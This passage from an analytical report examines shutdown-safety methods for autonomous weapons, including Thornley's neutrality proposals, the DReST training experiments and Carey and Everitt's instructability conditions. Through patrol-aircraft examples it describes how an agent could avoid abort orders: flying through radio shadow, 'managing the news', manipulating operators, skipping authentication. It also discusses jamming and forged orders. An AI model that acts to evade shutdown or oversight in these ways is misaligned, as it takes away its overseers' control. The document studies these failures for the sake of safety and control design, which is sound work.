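Thornley argues that an agent that chooses at random between short and long runs would not therefore resist shutdown half the time, because an agent in the real world almost never chooses between runs. It chooses between lotteries, which are actions that could each lead to several runs with various probabilities. The patrol aircraft might stop early or fly to the end on either route. The probabilities differ between the routes, but the possible lengths are the same, and Thornley calls such options same-length lotteries. He argues that a competent agent always faces choices of this kind, because an agent that gave some length a probability of exactly zero could never revise that estimate,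 whatever it observed.

The argument has four steps, and each needs extra conditions.

1. POST covers runs, so Thornley first extends it to lotteries, to show that the agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries. He assumes that the agent prefers one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible run of the first to some possible run of the second, and that its preferences never go round in a circle. He also assumes that an agent with any preference between lotteries that share only some lengths would prefer a lottery whose run is better in nearly every case and worse in none. He then constructs six lotteries for which this last condition would produce a circle, so the agent cannot have preferences of that kind.
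2. Next he assumes that an agent with no preference between several outcomes will not pay to change their odds. If a wheel at the ice-cream shop picks the flavour, a customer who would choose among the flavours at random does not bribe the server to bias the wheel. It follows that the agent never pays to shift probability from one run length to another, which Thornley calls Neutrality. More exactly, if one option is at least as good as another for every possible length, and better for at least one, the agent always chooses it.
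3. To get from Neutrality to allowing shutdown, he assumes that the agent never picks an option when it prefers another one on offer, and that resisting is costly. Costly means that for every way of resisting there is a way of allowing shutdown that is at least as good for every length and better for one. Thornley thinks this is almost always true, because time and energy spent on resisting cannot also go towards the goal.
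4. Neutrality gives no answer when an option is better for short runs and worse for long ones. For these cases Thornley gives each length its own utility function and puts the functions on a common scale. With transitive preferences and a weak form of a standard axiom about mixing lotteries, he proves Neutrality+.

Under Neutrality+, the agent chooses X over Y whenever

u₁(X₁) + u₂(X₂) + … > u₁(Y₁) + u₂(Y₂) + …

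where u₁(X₁) is the expected utility of X if the run ends at the first possible length, u₂(X₂) the same for the second length, and so on. The probabilities of the lengths do not appear. The proof moves small amounts of utility from one length to another, in swaps to which the agent is indifferent, until one option is at least as good for every length and Neutrality applies.

Designers set the common scale in training by making the agent indifferent between an extra point on a short run and an extra point on a long one. They can choose another exchange rate, which works like fixed odds of an abort. Suppose the aircraft can make a detour to photograph a second site. The detour earns 3 points if the run ends early, but lowers the score of a full run from 10 to 9. At equal rates, the detour scores 3 + 9 = 12 and flying straight on scores 0 + 10 = 10, so the aircraft takes the detour. If the designers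 expect one abort in five missions, they can give points on runs that end early a quarter of the weight of points on full runs. The detour then scores 0.75 + 9 = 9.75, so the aircraft flies straight on.

Thornley compares such an agent to a person who is certain that nothing they do can change their chance of dying at each moment, but who still saves money and makes plans. The compensated aircraft plans as if no abort order will ever come, whereas the neutral aircraft plans for possible abort orders using odds that its designers chose. Those odds do not change with new information, so if both sides announced a ceasefire for noon, the aircraft would keep using the old odds until somebody reset them.

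### The aircraft chooses a route

Suppose an aborted run ends at hour one. Otherwise, the ground crew switch the aircraft off at hour three, whichever route it took. This ignores the flight home for now. The last row of the table adds a low route through a valley, which gives a better view of the target.

| Route | Run ends at hour one | Run ends at hour three | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0 | 10 | 10 |
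| Shadowed | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Low | 0 | 11 | 11 |

Both routes score 0 if the mission is aborted, but if it runs in full, the open route scores 10 and the shadowed route scores 9. The aircraft therefore takes the open route whether commanders abort 1% of missions or 99%. The original aircraft switched to the shadowed route once commanders aborted more than about 13% of missions.

But the valley walls also block three in four abort orders, and the neutral aircraft takes the low route for the extra point. As before, 30 of the commander's 40 abort orders don't get through. The aircraft also won't give up anything to keep its abort receiver working, because it won't sacrifice anything to change its odds of being stopped.

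Thornley describes a similar case, which he calls accidental resistance. An agent that cares only about paperclips builds its factory in the most convenient place, which happens to be on top of its only shutdown button. The agent would have left the button alone if it had been somewhere else, so Thornley recommends having several ways to shut the agent down, because it is extremely unlikely to block all of them by chance. For the aircraft, that could mean a satellite link and a relay aircraft as well as the ground transmitter.

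The distinction he draws is real, and engineers can test it by moving the transmitter to the other end of the valley. The neutral aircraft will fly the same route, whereas the original aircraft would follow the radio shadow. "By chance" is still a weak assurance for a weapon. Ground that hides an aircraft from enemy radar also hides it from friendly transmitters on the ground, and an enemy is likely to put jammers near whatever is worth attacking. The best routes for the mission will therefore often have the worst reception, on several links at once. A relay overhead helps because it has a line of sight into the valley. Where there is none, the mission plan needs a minimum standard of reception that the planner cannot trade away.

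Thornley also concedes that neutral agents can "manage the news" by arranging in advance for good missions to continue and bad ones to be stopped. Like the compensated aircraft, the neutral one would blur its pictures of a command vehicle that headquarters wants to capture. Thornley replies that an agent gains this way only if it commits before it knows what it will find. Committing takes resources, he argues, and the way that uses the fewest will probably be obvious to the people watching. For a weapon, though, the commitment could be a camera setting chosen before the target comes into view, which uses almost no resources and looks innocent. Designers should prevent the planner from changing such settings.

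### A reward for varying the run length

Training normally rewards the best action every time, so it produces fixed choices. Thornley's method rewards variety. The agent goes through a series of runs in the same situation without remembering earlier ones, and it earns less for a run length it has already chosen often. The name for this is Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. For collecting something of value c, the reward in run number i is

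λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is how many times the agent has already chosen this length in the series, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could have collected in a run of this length.

Suppose λ = 0.9, there are two possible lengths, and the agent always collects the maximum. Over two runs, an agent that always picks the same length earns 1 and then 0.95, about 1.95 in total. An agent that tosses a coin each time averages a total of about 2.00. An agent with a memory could do better by alternating, so the method withholds it. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) prove in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* that a policy that maximizes this reward chooses evenly between lengths and does as well as possible within each.

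Dividing by m makes rewards comparable across run lengths, but it causes a problem for the patrol aircraft. An aborted run is worth 0 however well it goes, so m is 0 and the reward is undefined. Designers would have to score something in aborted runs, such as a safe return.

The first experiment used a small grid with three coins and a button that delayed shutdown by four steps. Ten agents trained with an ordinary reward learned to press the button almost every time and collect the coin worth 3. Ten trained with DReST pressed it about half the time. When they pressed it, they collected the coin worth 3, and when they did not, they collected the coin worth 2, the most valuable one they could reach.

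Thornley and colleagues measure usefulness, the share of the available coins that the agent collects given the run length it chose, and neutrality, the entropy of its choice of length. With two lengths, neutrality runs from 0, when the agent always picks the same one, to 1, when it picks each equally often. An agent that picks one length 89% of the time still scores 0.5. In a separate test they left out the division by m, varied the value of one coin and kept the other at 1. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 for values from 0.1 to 10, which they take as evidence that developers need only a rough estimate of m.

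Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, switched from tables to neural networks. They trained agents on 976 small grids and tested them on 200 others with designs not seen in training.

| Agent | Usefulness on new grids | Neutrality on new grids |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
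| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The DReST agents were more useful than the ordinary agents on new grids but did worse on the training grids. Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choice kept the DReST agents from memorising. An agent that chose one length about 79 times in 100 would score 0.75 for neutrality, so these agents were still some way from an even split.

Safe interruptibility has no general proof for policy-gradient methods such as PPO and A2C. It does have one for Q-learning, but standard versions of Q-learning cannot learn to choose at random, so DReST does not suit them. A developer therefore cannot simply combine DReST with safe interruptibility. In the journal version of the first paper, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) also object that safe interruptibility ensures only that training never rewards an agent for avoiding shutdown. The agent might still learn to avoid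 shutdown by generalising badly from something else.

None of these grids tests the step from POST to Neutrality, because no action in them has an uncertain result. A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* tests it on two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It trains the models on choices between runs of known length, short or long, and then gives them choices where the length is uncertain. In one example, the model has to draft a mayor's speech. It has a 60 per cent chance of an early shutdown, with a speech scoring 4, and a 40 per cent chance of a late one, with a speech scoring 9. It can put in effort to cut the chance of an early shutdown to 30 per cent, but the speeches then score 3 and 8. This raises the expected score from 6 to 6.5 but lowers the score for each length, as the shadowed route does for the aircraft.

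| Model | Average probability of paying to change the shutdown time | Share of prompts where paying is the likeliest choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before DReST | 0.620 | 0.594 |
| Qwen, after | 0.297 | 0.006 |
| Llama, before | 0.418 | 0.530 |
| Llama, after | 0.227 | 0.000 |

Training moved both models in the direction the theory predicts, on a kind of choice they had not been trained on. But the theory predicts a probability of zero, and it is still between 0.2 and 0.3. Llama also overgeneralised, becoming less likely to influence its shutdown time even when doing so would have improved its score for every length.

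### Trades that leave the agent worse off

Philosophers have long objected that incomplete preferences make an agent exploitable. Suppose the aircraft holds a plan for a full run worth 10. It is offered a plan that ends at hour one and, because it has no preference between the two, it may accept. It is then offered a full run worth 9, and it may accept again. It has traded 10 for 9 without accepting a plan it liked less than the one it held. Decision theorists call such a series of trades a money pump.

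Thornley's answer is resolute choice, making a plan and sticking to it. An aircraft that had settled on the full run worth 10 would refuse any series of swaps ending in 9. Some philosophers consider this irrational, since the agent's choice between two options depends on what it turned down earlier. Thornley replies that engineers need only know whether an agent can behave this way, and it plainly can. In a weapon, the rule should apply only to swaps the planner itself considers, because an abort order has to override the plan.

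More worryingly, an agent that foresees the pump might complete its preferences in advance, which would put it back on the knife edge. Thornley thinks a resolute agent has no reason to do this. He is less confident about a related problem. Neutral agents violate Independence, the axiom that mixing two options with the same third one should not reverse the preference between them. Money pumps exist for that violation too, and an agent might respond by adopting preferences that lead it to resist shutdown. He replies that an agent would find it difficult to change its own preferences and would need substantial resources to do it, and that the method needing the fewest resources would probably be easy to see.

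That reply is stronger for a weapon whose software stays fixed after it leaves the factory. Drift is more likely to come from its developers' updates. Every agent that Cullen and colleagues trained with an ordinary reward scored zero for neutrality, so an update that rewarded only mission success could unintentionally erode the weapon's neutrality. Developers would need to measure neutrality again after each round of training.

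### What neutrality gives up

Thorstad objects that owners usually care how long a machine runs. In one of his examples, a run lasts two steps, and pressing a button adds three more in which the agent can collect more coins. An agent with POST picks between the two lengths at random, however many coins the longer run offers. He compares it to someone who reasons that they will be better off not paying their taxes, whether or not they go to jail. Thornley discusses a similar puzzle and answers that his agent makes no mistake, because it has no preference for the longer run. That defends the agent's logic, but the owner still loses the extra coins whenever the agent picks the shorter run.

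Part of this loss is acceptable for a weapon. If a launcher has not appeared by the end of the patrol, the neutral aircraft will not sacrifice anything to stay longer. A commander can order the extension instead, and the HALO Act would forbid the weapon from extending its own time without human authorisation anyway.

Recklessness is a larger problem. Thornley shows that a neutral agent will choose a slightly better plan even if that plan makes an early shutdown almost certain. Suppose a shortcut over a town raises the value of a full run from 10 to 10.2 but alarms the commander so much that he aborts 95 missions in 100. The aircraft takes the shortcut and completes 5 missions in 100, when it would have completed 60 on the open route. Thornley's remedy is to stop the agent and retrain it with a score that includes what people left out, in this case the risk to the town. That works well in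 a simulator, but in service it relies on the commander noticing the problem in time on every flight until the update arrives.

Thorstad also questions whether the 2024 theorem describes the situation that matters, since the agent in it acts before anyone has asked it to stop. His dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. He argues that an order to shut down similarly gives an agent evidence that carrying on would be bad, and that an agent that cares about what people want will treat disobeying as a loss in itself. An aircraft that scores launchers might infer from an abort that its target is a tractor. An abort ordered because of a ceasefire gives it no reason to change the score, because the target is still a launcher. Thorstad is arguing about existential catastrophe, where a warning carries a great deal of information, but a recallable weapon also has to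 stop when the order carries no information about the target.

### An abort does not shorten the run

In the table of routes, an abort ends the run, but in practice the aircraft flies home. Suppose it receives an abort order at minute 60, waits over the sea for a safe landing slot, and reaches the ground crew at minute 180, when it would have returned from a completed mission. The two runs have the same length, so POST allows the aircraft to prefer the completed one. It then compares 6 with 8.1 when choosing a route, as it did at the start, and takes the shadowed one. POST also allows no preference between completed missions that last 170 and 180 minutes, even if one hit the target and the other missed, because their lengths differ.

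Two ideas in Thornley's paper can be combined to fix this. He notes in a footnote, crediting other researchers, that conditions like POST could be used whenever people want an agent to have preferences within each of several contexts but none between them. Elsewhere he suggests defining shutdown as the receipt of a particular signal, with "never received" as one of the possible lengths. He does this so that a robot will avoid being run over, which a neutral agent might otherwise not bother to do. For a weapon, the context can be the time at which it receives an abort order. It then ranks missions with an order at minute 60 against one another, and missions with no order against one another, but never ranks missions across the groups. The landing time no longer matters, and the weapon again prefers the open route, by 10 to 9.

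This change also gives the aircraft reasons to abort well. The compensated aircraft left its reserve fuel behind because doing so gained it 0.1 on a full mission. Suppose a safe return after an order at minute 60 is worth 4, and coming down short of base is worth 0. At equal rates, carrying the reserve gives 4 + 9.9 = 13.9 and leaving it behind gives 0 + 10 = 10, so the neutral aircraft carries it.

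Designers have to decide whether an abort counts from when the commander sends the order or from when the weapon receives it. Suppose they group missions by the time of sending and score only destroyed targets. If an order goes out, the aircraft on the open route scores 0. On the shadowed route it misses three orders in four and carries on, so it scores 0.75 × 9 = 6.75 on average. Adding the scores for missions without an order, 10 and 9, gives 10 for the open route and 15.75 for the shadowed one, so the weapon again has an incentive to avoid orders.

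If the designers instead score any attack after a sent order at −20, even the low route's score falls to 11 − 15 = −4. The aircraft then stays where it can receive orders and has a reason to protect its receiver. But this works only if the designers get that score right, and POST was supposed to hold even when scores are wrong. Grouping by receipt is safer for designers who doubt their own scoring, provided that separate rules protect the link. The experiments so far have varied run length but not the time of an order.

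### Random choice in an armed system

In the gridworlds, an agent succeeds if it presses the delay button half the time. A simulator built around abort times would likewise teach an aircraft to choose the option that keeps the order from arriving in about half its practice decisions. Thornley's case for this training depends on the agent behaving differently when outcomes are uncertain. Instead of choosing at random, it should then consistently refuse to give up anything for a delay. The language models showed most of this change, but not all of it.

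A network of this kind gives each option a probability, and the weapon can either draw at random from those probabilities or always take the most likely option. With the trained Qwen model, a system that drew at random would have given something up to change its shutdown time in about 30 prompts out of 100, compared with fewer than one for a system that always took the most likely option. A fielded weapon should take the most likely option, which also lets investigators reproduce its decisions.

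The problem is harder for a single-use loitering munition, whose run ends within a minute if it strikes now but may last an hour if it waits. A planner that treats these lengths as certain has no preference between the two runs, so it would choose at random whether to attack or wait. Thornley would say that a competent planner leaves some probability on every length. For example, the munition might fail to explode and lie on the ground transmitting for an hour. But at equal rates, Neutrality+ gives that one-in-a-million dud as much weight as the ordinary strike. Grouping runs by when the order is sent, rather than when it is received, avoids this because a commander can send an order to a munition that no longer exists.

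No commander could take responsibility for an attack that depended on a random choice. The specification can forbid such attacks by requiring the weapon to take an option without force, or ask an operator, whenever the planner has no preference and one of the options uses force. Under Thornley's definition, a choice that always goes the same way is a preference, so this rule makes the weapon slightly less neutral, in favor of holding its fire.

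## When the abort order is lost, jammed or forged

The proofs behind utility indifference and safe interruptibility assume that the stop signal arrives on time and is genuine. In the two-decision model of Soares and colleagues, only the programmers can press the button, and the agent always learns whether they have pressed it before it acts again. Abort orders reach a weapon by radio, so an order may never arrive, may arrive after the bomb has been released, or may have been sent by the enemy. Even a weapon with no reason to avoid abort orders needs a rule for each of these cases.

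### What silence should mean

Suppose commanders launch 100 sorties and order 10 of them to abort. Jamming cuts the link to 30 sorties, at the same rate whether or not they were ordered to abort, so it blocks 3 of the 10 abort orders and also cuts off 27 of the 90 sorties that should go ahead.

| Rule when the link is silent | Aborts missed | Missions given up |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 3 | 0 |
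| Stop | 0 | 27 |

Stopping is the better rule if one missed abort does more harm than nine lost missions. That ratio depends on how often commanders abort. It would be one if they recalled half of all sorties, and 99 if they recalled one in a hundred. Doubling the number of jammed sorties would double both the missed aborts and the lost missions and leave the ratio at nine, so a buyer who cannot predict the enemy's jamming can still choose a rule.

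The assumption that jamming is independent of abort orders is less plausible. Commanders probably call off more attacks near towns and headquarters, where jammers also tend to be. If jamming covered 6 of the 10 aborts and 24 of the other sorties, a missed abort would only have to be worse than four lost missions to justify aborting whenever the link is jammed.

The case for continuing is that a commander approved the mission and silence gives no new information about the target. The enemy would also exploit a weapon that stops, because a jammer would then protect anything near it. If jamming spread to 90 sorties, the stopping rule would give up 81 missions. If the weapon continues, the enemy gains nothing by jamming the abort link, because the link carries only orders that would spare targets on the enemy's own side. Jamming aimed at video or navigation may still block the link.

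The argument for stopping when contact is lost is that a commander can usually send the aircraft again but cannot undo a strike on a bus. Some missed aborts only waste a bomb on an empty site, though, so one rule for every mission makes little sense. Planners could set the aircraft to continue against a warship on the open sea and to stop against a launcher beside a main road. A gun that defends a ship should continue, because otherwise an enemy could disable it by jamming its link before attacking.

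A weapon that only listens for abort orders cannot follow the stopping rule, because it cannot tell a jammed link from a commander who has sent no order. It needs a regular signal confirming that the link works, and designers have to decide how many missed signals count as silence. Suppose a signal is sent every 10 seconds and ordinary interference blocks one in ten at random. An aircraft that turns back after three misses in a row would needlessly abandon more than a quarter of its hour-long flights. Waiting for six would reduce that to about one in 3,000, but delay the stop by up to half a minute. Designers can set a stricter limit for releasing a bomb than for flying. They might let the aircraft fly through a minute of silence, but allow it to release its bomb only if a signal has arrived in the last 10 seconds.

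The aircraft can also try to restore contact before it applies either rule, by climbing or by circling somewhere with better reception. If this works on 20 of the 30 silent sorties, the remaining 10 contain one abort order and nine good missions, so applying the stopping rule loses nine good missions instead of 27. Trying to restore contact uses fuel and adds to the time the aircraft spends within range of air defences.

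Messages can arrive out of order, so an aircraft has to sort them by the time they were sent. Suppose a commander confirms an attack at noon and cancels it five seconds later, but a relay delays the confirmation by 20 seconds. An aircraft that obeys the last message to arrive would resume the attack.

### What the rules prescribe and what weapons do

The US Department of Defense's 2012 directive barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting and engaging targets that no one had already selected if their communications degraded or failed. The 2023 directive has no such clause, but its categories have some of the same effect. A weapon is exempt from the senior review as semi-autonomous only if it has no mode in which it is meant to work as an autonomous weapon, and choosing its own targets whenever the link fails would be such a mode.

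Neither version specifies whether an autonomous weapon should continue or stop. The 2023 text lists degraded communications, jamming and spoofing as causes of failure, and it requires weapons to function as anticipated against enemies who adapt. A developer could meet both provisions with either rule, provided the weapon followed it predictably. The HALO Act's ban on selecting new targets after losing contact does not settle the patrol aircraft's case, because the aircraft already has a target when the order fails to arrive. The White House memorandum calls for a yearly review of the directive, so the Pentagon will have regular chances to choose a rule.

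Remotely piloted aircraft have followed a version of the stopping rule for decades. The crew loads a lost-link plan before take-off. If contact is lost for longer than a set time, the aircraft typically flies to a chosen point, circles while the crew tries to reconnect, and then heads for a recovery site. This suits a surveillance aircraft, because little is lost if it returns early. For an armed aircraft, the plan also has to keep the weapons off while it circles.

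Most weapons built for jammed battlefields continue their mission after losing the link. Just Security reports that early versions of the American Switchblade 600 munition could pursue an operator-selected target even after losing the data link. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 raid on airfields deep inside Russia, operators picked the final targets, but the drones could adjust their flight paths after losing the radio signal. The Russian V2U can reportedly find and choose its own targets with no link at all. The armies that buy these weapons clearly expect to lose the link often, but that is only indirect evidence of how often links fail. Reliable public figures are scarce, and an average would be a poor guide to a particular stretch of front on a particular day. The figure of 30 sorties in 100 used above is an assumption made for the calculation.

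A human's choice of target also becomes outdated while a weapon is out of contact. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the original approval still covers each tank. The approval for a weapon that continues its attack when it loses contact therefore needs an expiry time, based on how quickly the target or its surroundings can change.

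### Shutdown instructability

The methods so far concern what the weapon wants. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define a property that covers the whole path from the human's judgement to the machine's behaviour. In their model an agent acts, a human decides whether to request shutdown, and the agent acts again. The system, including anything it has created, then either shuts down or does not. Because the request and the shutdown are separate events, the model has room for a jammer between them. An agent is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

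- Obedience: if the human requests shutdown, the system shuts down with probability 1.
- Vigilance: the agent's behaviour ensures that the human requests shutdown whenever, on the information the human has, continuing would be worse.
- Caution: on average, shutting the system down would not leave the human below a chosen neutral level.

An agent with all three never leaves the human below the neutral level on average. When continuing would be worse than stopping, the vigilant human asks for a stop and the agent obeys. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The agent therefore does at least as well as one that always stops, and caution means that always stopping leaves the human at or above the neutral level on average.

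Obedience closes the gap in indifference that Theorem 6 of Soares and colleagues exposed, since a dead receiver or a runaway drone makes the shutdown fail. Carey and Everitt point out that an indifferent agent also has no reason to make sure the human gives the right instruction, and vigilance covers this second gap.

By this definition, stopping is clearly the better response to silence. A weapon that stops obeys all 10 abort orders, whereas one that continues obeys only 7 and so fails on obedience. The 27 missions lost to needless stops do not count against a weapon, so a buyer must separately require that it does its job. Stopping is unsafe for a ship's gun during a missile attack, so the gun fails on caution and cannot satisfy the definition, whatever its software does.

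A commander can always stay vigilant by aborting every mission, but needs good information to avoid aborting safe strikes. Suppose a strike is worth 10 if the site is clear and −100 if a bus is there, which happens one time in ten. With working video, the commander aborts only when a bus appears, for an average of 0.9 × 10 = 9. If jamming cuts the video but still lets short orders through, letting the attack continue is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so a vigilant commander has to abort every mission, for an average of 0. Carey and Everitt note that more information about what the agent will do next lets the human stay vigilant with fewer stops. For a weapon, that means reporting its planned release time as well as its picture of the target.

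The aircraft must also send an accurate picture. If it sends the same reassuring image whether or not a bus is there, the commander can't use the image to tell whether there is one, and a commander who trusts it is not vigilant. The definition counts this as a fault in the weapon. It also makes instructability depend on both the system and the human, so a weapon that qualifies with a crew watching a single aircraft may not qualify with one operator watching twenty.

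Carey and Everitt concede that constant supervision may be impractical. Their alternative is shutdown alignment, in which the system stops whenever stopping would leave the human better off, with or without a request. This would let a jammed aircraft call off its own attack if it recognised a bus. But a shutdown-aligned system can still ignore its human. In their running example, a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user asks counts as shutdown aligned, because it has worked out what the user really wants. If the user's wishes changed, the chatbot would obstruct them. They prove that only obedience and vigilance together prevent this, provided the change leaves the human vigilant. A ceasefire changes the commander's wishes in this way, and the aircraft's cameras cannot detect it.

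Four algorithms come some way towards the property:

| Algorithm | What Carey and Everitt prove |
|---|---|
| Utility indifference | A weaker form of instructability, if the agent can still obey whatever it did first and indifference happens to keep the human vigilant |
| Causal indifference | The full property, if some obedient policy exists and the agent's best policy keeps the human vigilant and is cautious |
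| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | Shutdown alignment, if the agent learns the human's values and sees what the human sees, among other conditions |
| Constrained optimisation | The full property, whenever any policy has it |

The weaker form covers only the orders that people give in the model. It guarantees nothing about an order that never occurs in the model, such as an abort on a mission that the model treats as certain to go ahead.

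Causal indifference, which Taylor proposed in 2016, adds the mission score, calculated as if the commander's decision were fixed at "no order", to the abort score, calculated as if it were fixed at "order". The agent cannot change a fixed decision, so it has no reason to influence the commander, but the second score gives it a reason to be ready for an order. The sum also determines what the aircraft does when it hears nothing. Suppose a completed mission scores 10, a stop 0 and an attack after an order −k, and jamming affects 30 per cent of flights. Continuing on silence is worth 10 − 0.3k and stopping is worth 7, so the aircraft stops once k passes 10. If commanders abort one sortie in ten, the break-even should be 90, the value of nine missions. To get that result, designers would have to weight the first score nine times as heavily as the second.

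Neither kind of indifference gives the agent a reason to keep the human informed, so both proofs have to assume vigilance. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the agent tries to learn and serve the human's preferences, but it may disregard orders if it starts with wrong beliefs about those preferences or if the human is not fully rational. Constrained optimisation, Carey and Everitt's own proposal, maximises any score subject to the three conditions, so it works almost by definition. But vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility function, and Carey and Everitt admit that designers who had that function could just build an agent to maximise it. Obedience needs only a definition of shutdown, so it is the condition a weapons buyer can use now, with a required rate of obedience, such as 99 orders in 100, instead of certainty.

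### When the enemy alters what the weapon sees

An enemy can fake the weapon's surroundings as well as its orders. In *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018) observe that earlier work on safe interruptibility assumed that the agent perceives its situation correctly and that people can interrupt it anywhere, and they drop both assumptions.

Their smallest example has three situations, and an operator can interrupt the agent in only one of them, the hub. From the hub the agent can visit either of the others and return for a reward. In the better one, the right move gives a reward of 16, but the wrong move gives a penalty of 30 and leaves the agent stuck there. An attacker makes that situation look like the hub. The best move at the hub is the wrong move there, so an agent that always does what looks best repeats it indefinitely, and nobody can interrupt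 it.

An agent that sometimes makes a different move escapes this kind of trap. If it makes a different move one time in ten, it needs about ten tries on average to escape, but it also makes one move in ten badly when nobody is attacking it. Åslund and colleagues describe this trade-off. Earlier work sought a probability of 1 that the agent ends up following the best policy, and so implicitly accepted a probability of 0 that it escapes such a trap.

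They recommend that the agent permanently keep some randomness in its choices, spread fairly evenly over the alternatives, because an attacker can prepare for a single second choice as easily as for the first. The agent should almost never take moves it knows to be disastrous, and it should carry out interruptions without any randomness. They prove that such an agent can still be safely interruptible. The proofs cover agents that store their values in tables, and the guarantee that learning settles on the right values holds only until someone tampers with what the agent sees.

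For the patrol aircraft, the randomness could go into the choice of route, but not into the decision to use force. Suppose a second route is as open as the first but worth 9 instead of 10. If the aircraft always takes the better route, the enemy can put a jammer there and block every abort order. If it takes the second route on 20 flights in 100, the average mission loses 0.2 in value and the same jammer covers only 80 flights. A weapon can recover from a loss of contact without random moves, because its clock still measures the time since the last genuine signal even when its picture of the ground is false. A rule that sends the aircraft to a known point after a set time without contact does this without reducing the value of ordinary flights, though an enemy who also falsifies its navigation could keep it from finding the point.

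### Forged orders

Suppose the enemy transmits forged abort orders on 20 of the 100 sorties. A weapon that accepts anything resembling an order abandons 18 missions that should have gone ahead. Forgery matters most against weapons that continue when the link is silent, because the enemy can stop the others by jamming.

The 2012 directive listed "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties" among the consequences of failure that designers had to minimise. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the 2023 directive drops the phrase. An official told the group that the department had removed it for technical accuracy and because the word "control" had raised questions. The omission matters little for forged orders, because the 2023 directive still requires testing and monitoring to ensure that weapons "resist interference by unauthorized parties".

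The three methods do not make a weapon protect its abort orders from loss, jamming or forgery. As an example that ignores genuine aborts, suppose that checking whether an order is genuine uses processing power and lowers the value of a completed mission from 10 to 9.9, and that without the check, forged orders end half of all flights.

| Aircraft | Value with the check | Value without it | Choice |
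|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.9 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | Checks |
| Compensated | 9.9 | 10 | Skips the check |
| Neutral | 0 + 9.9 | 0 + 10 | Skips the check |

The original aircraft has an incentive to check orders because a forged one could stop it flying, but the same incentive would lead it to find fault with genuine orders. Compensation and neutrality remove that incentive, which was its only incentive to keep out forgeries. They also remove the incentive to stay in contact, so neither the compensated nor the neutral aircraft would give up 0.1 to climb out of jamming. Safe interruptibility doesn't exclude forged orders either, because its definition covers any rule for starting an interruption, including one that the enemy triggers.

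Designers could group the neutral aircraft's missions by the orders that commanders actually sent. A mission cut short by a forged order would then count as a failure with no order sent, and the check would score higher, 9.9 to 5. But this grouping can also bring back the incentive to miss genuine orders. It is safer to require authentication and link maintenance as functions that the planner cannot skip or trade for mission value.

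Authentication should establish that an authorised person sent the message, that nobody has altered it, and that it is meant for this weapon on this mission. It should also establish that the message is recent, since an enemy could record a genuine order and retransmit it later. How strict the check should be depends on what a forgery could do. A false cancellation of an abort restarts an attack that the commander has stopped, so cancellations deserve a stricter check than aborts. A false diversion could deliver an armed aircraft to the enemy, and designers can limit that damage by making the aircraft accept only destinations in the mission plan. The plan also needs a way to withdraw someone's authority during the flight, in case the enemy captures a ground station whose orders would pass every check.

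A strict check will sometimes reject a genuine order. If it rejects one in fifty, then in every 100 sorties the weapon misses about 0.14 of the 7 genuine aborts that get through the jamming, but avoids losing 18 missions to forged orders. In practice the rejections are unlikely to be spread evenly. An aircraft with a wrong clock or out-of-date codes may refuse every order it receives, and if it otherwise flies normally, nobody will notice until a commander tries to stop it. Designers can expose the fault earlier by applying the same check to the regular signal that confirms the link, so that the aircraft treats messages it cannot verify as silence. If it also reports which signals it has accepted, the operator will learn of the fault within minutes of take-off.

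## Fitting the methods into real military control systems

Utility indifference and Neutrality+ change how a planner scores its options, while safe interruptibility and DReST change how a system learns. None of these methods applies to a weapon that neither scores options nor learns. In some new systems, the software that chooses the weapon's next action is not on board the weapon.

### Fixed programs

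The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition from the late 1980s, needs no operator after launch. It can find and destroy radars whose exact positions were unknown beforehand, and it can return to base if it finds none (Simmons-Edler, Badman et al., 2024, *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*). *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko et al., 2025) describes such early weapons as predictable, with simple tracking functions.

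The Harpy selects its own target, so it counts as an autonomous weapon system, but like the Phalanx gun it can't rank being stopped as worse, so none of the three methods applies. To make such a weapon recallable, engineers would give it a receiver, add program code to carry out the abort, and set the last abort point late enough in the attack. It could still miss orders if its designers always make it fly low, but it would miss them at the same rate however often commanders called off attacks. Setting a minimum standard of reception in the mission plan would fix this problem.

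### Planners with a written objective

Model-predictive control is a common way to steer a machine by a written formula. The controller predicts what will happen over a short period under various sequences of commands, scores each sequence with the formula, carries out the first step of the best one and repeats. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) uses it to coordinate a group of robots. Those robots are unarmed, and it is hard to find a military planner whose mission formula has been published. Simmons-Edler and colleagues complained in 2024 that governments and manufacturers are often vague about what the targeting software in loitering munitions can do, so outsiders have little chance of seeing the formula a real one uses.

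A controller that looks a few seconds ahead and scores fuel and distance from the planned path has no reason to avoid an abort, because aborts don't appear in its formula. The risk is greater in a planner that covers the whole mission and counts the chance of finishing it, because aborts can lower that chance even if no engineer wrote them into the objective. Suppose the planner estimates each route's completion rate from 100 past flights. On the open route, 60 flights finished and commanders aborted 40. On the shadowed route, 90 finished and commanders aborted 10. If the software counts aborts as failures to finish, as it does engine failures and losses to enemy fire, it stores completion rates of 0.6 and 0.9. The patrol aircraft then scores the open route at 6 and the shadowed route at 8.1, and takes the shadowed one.

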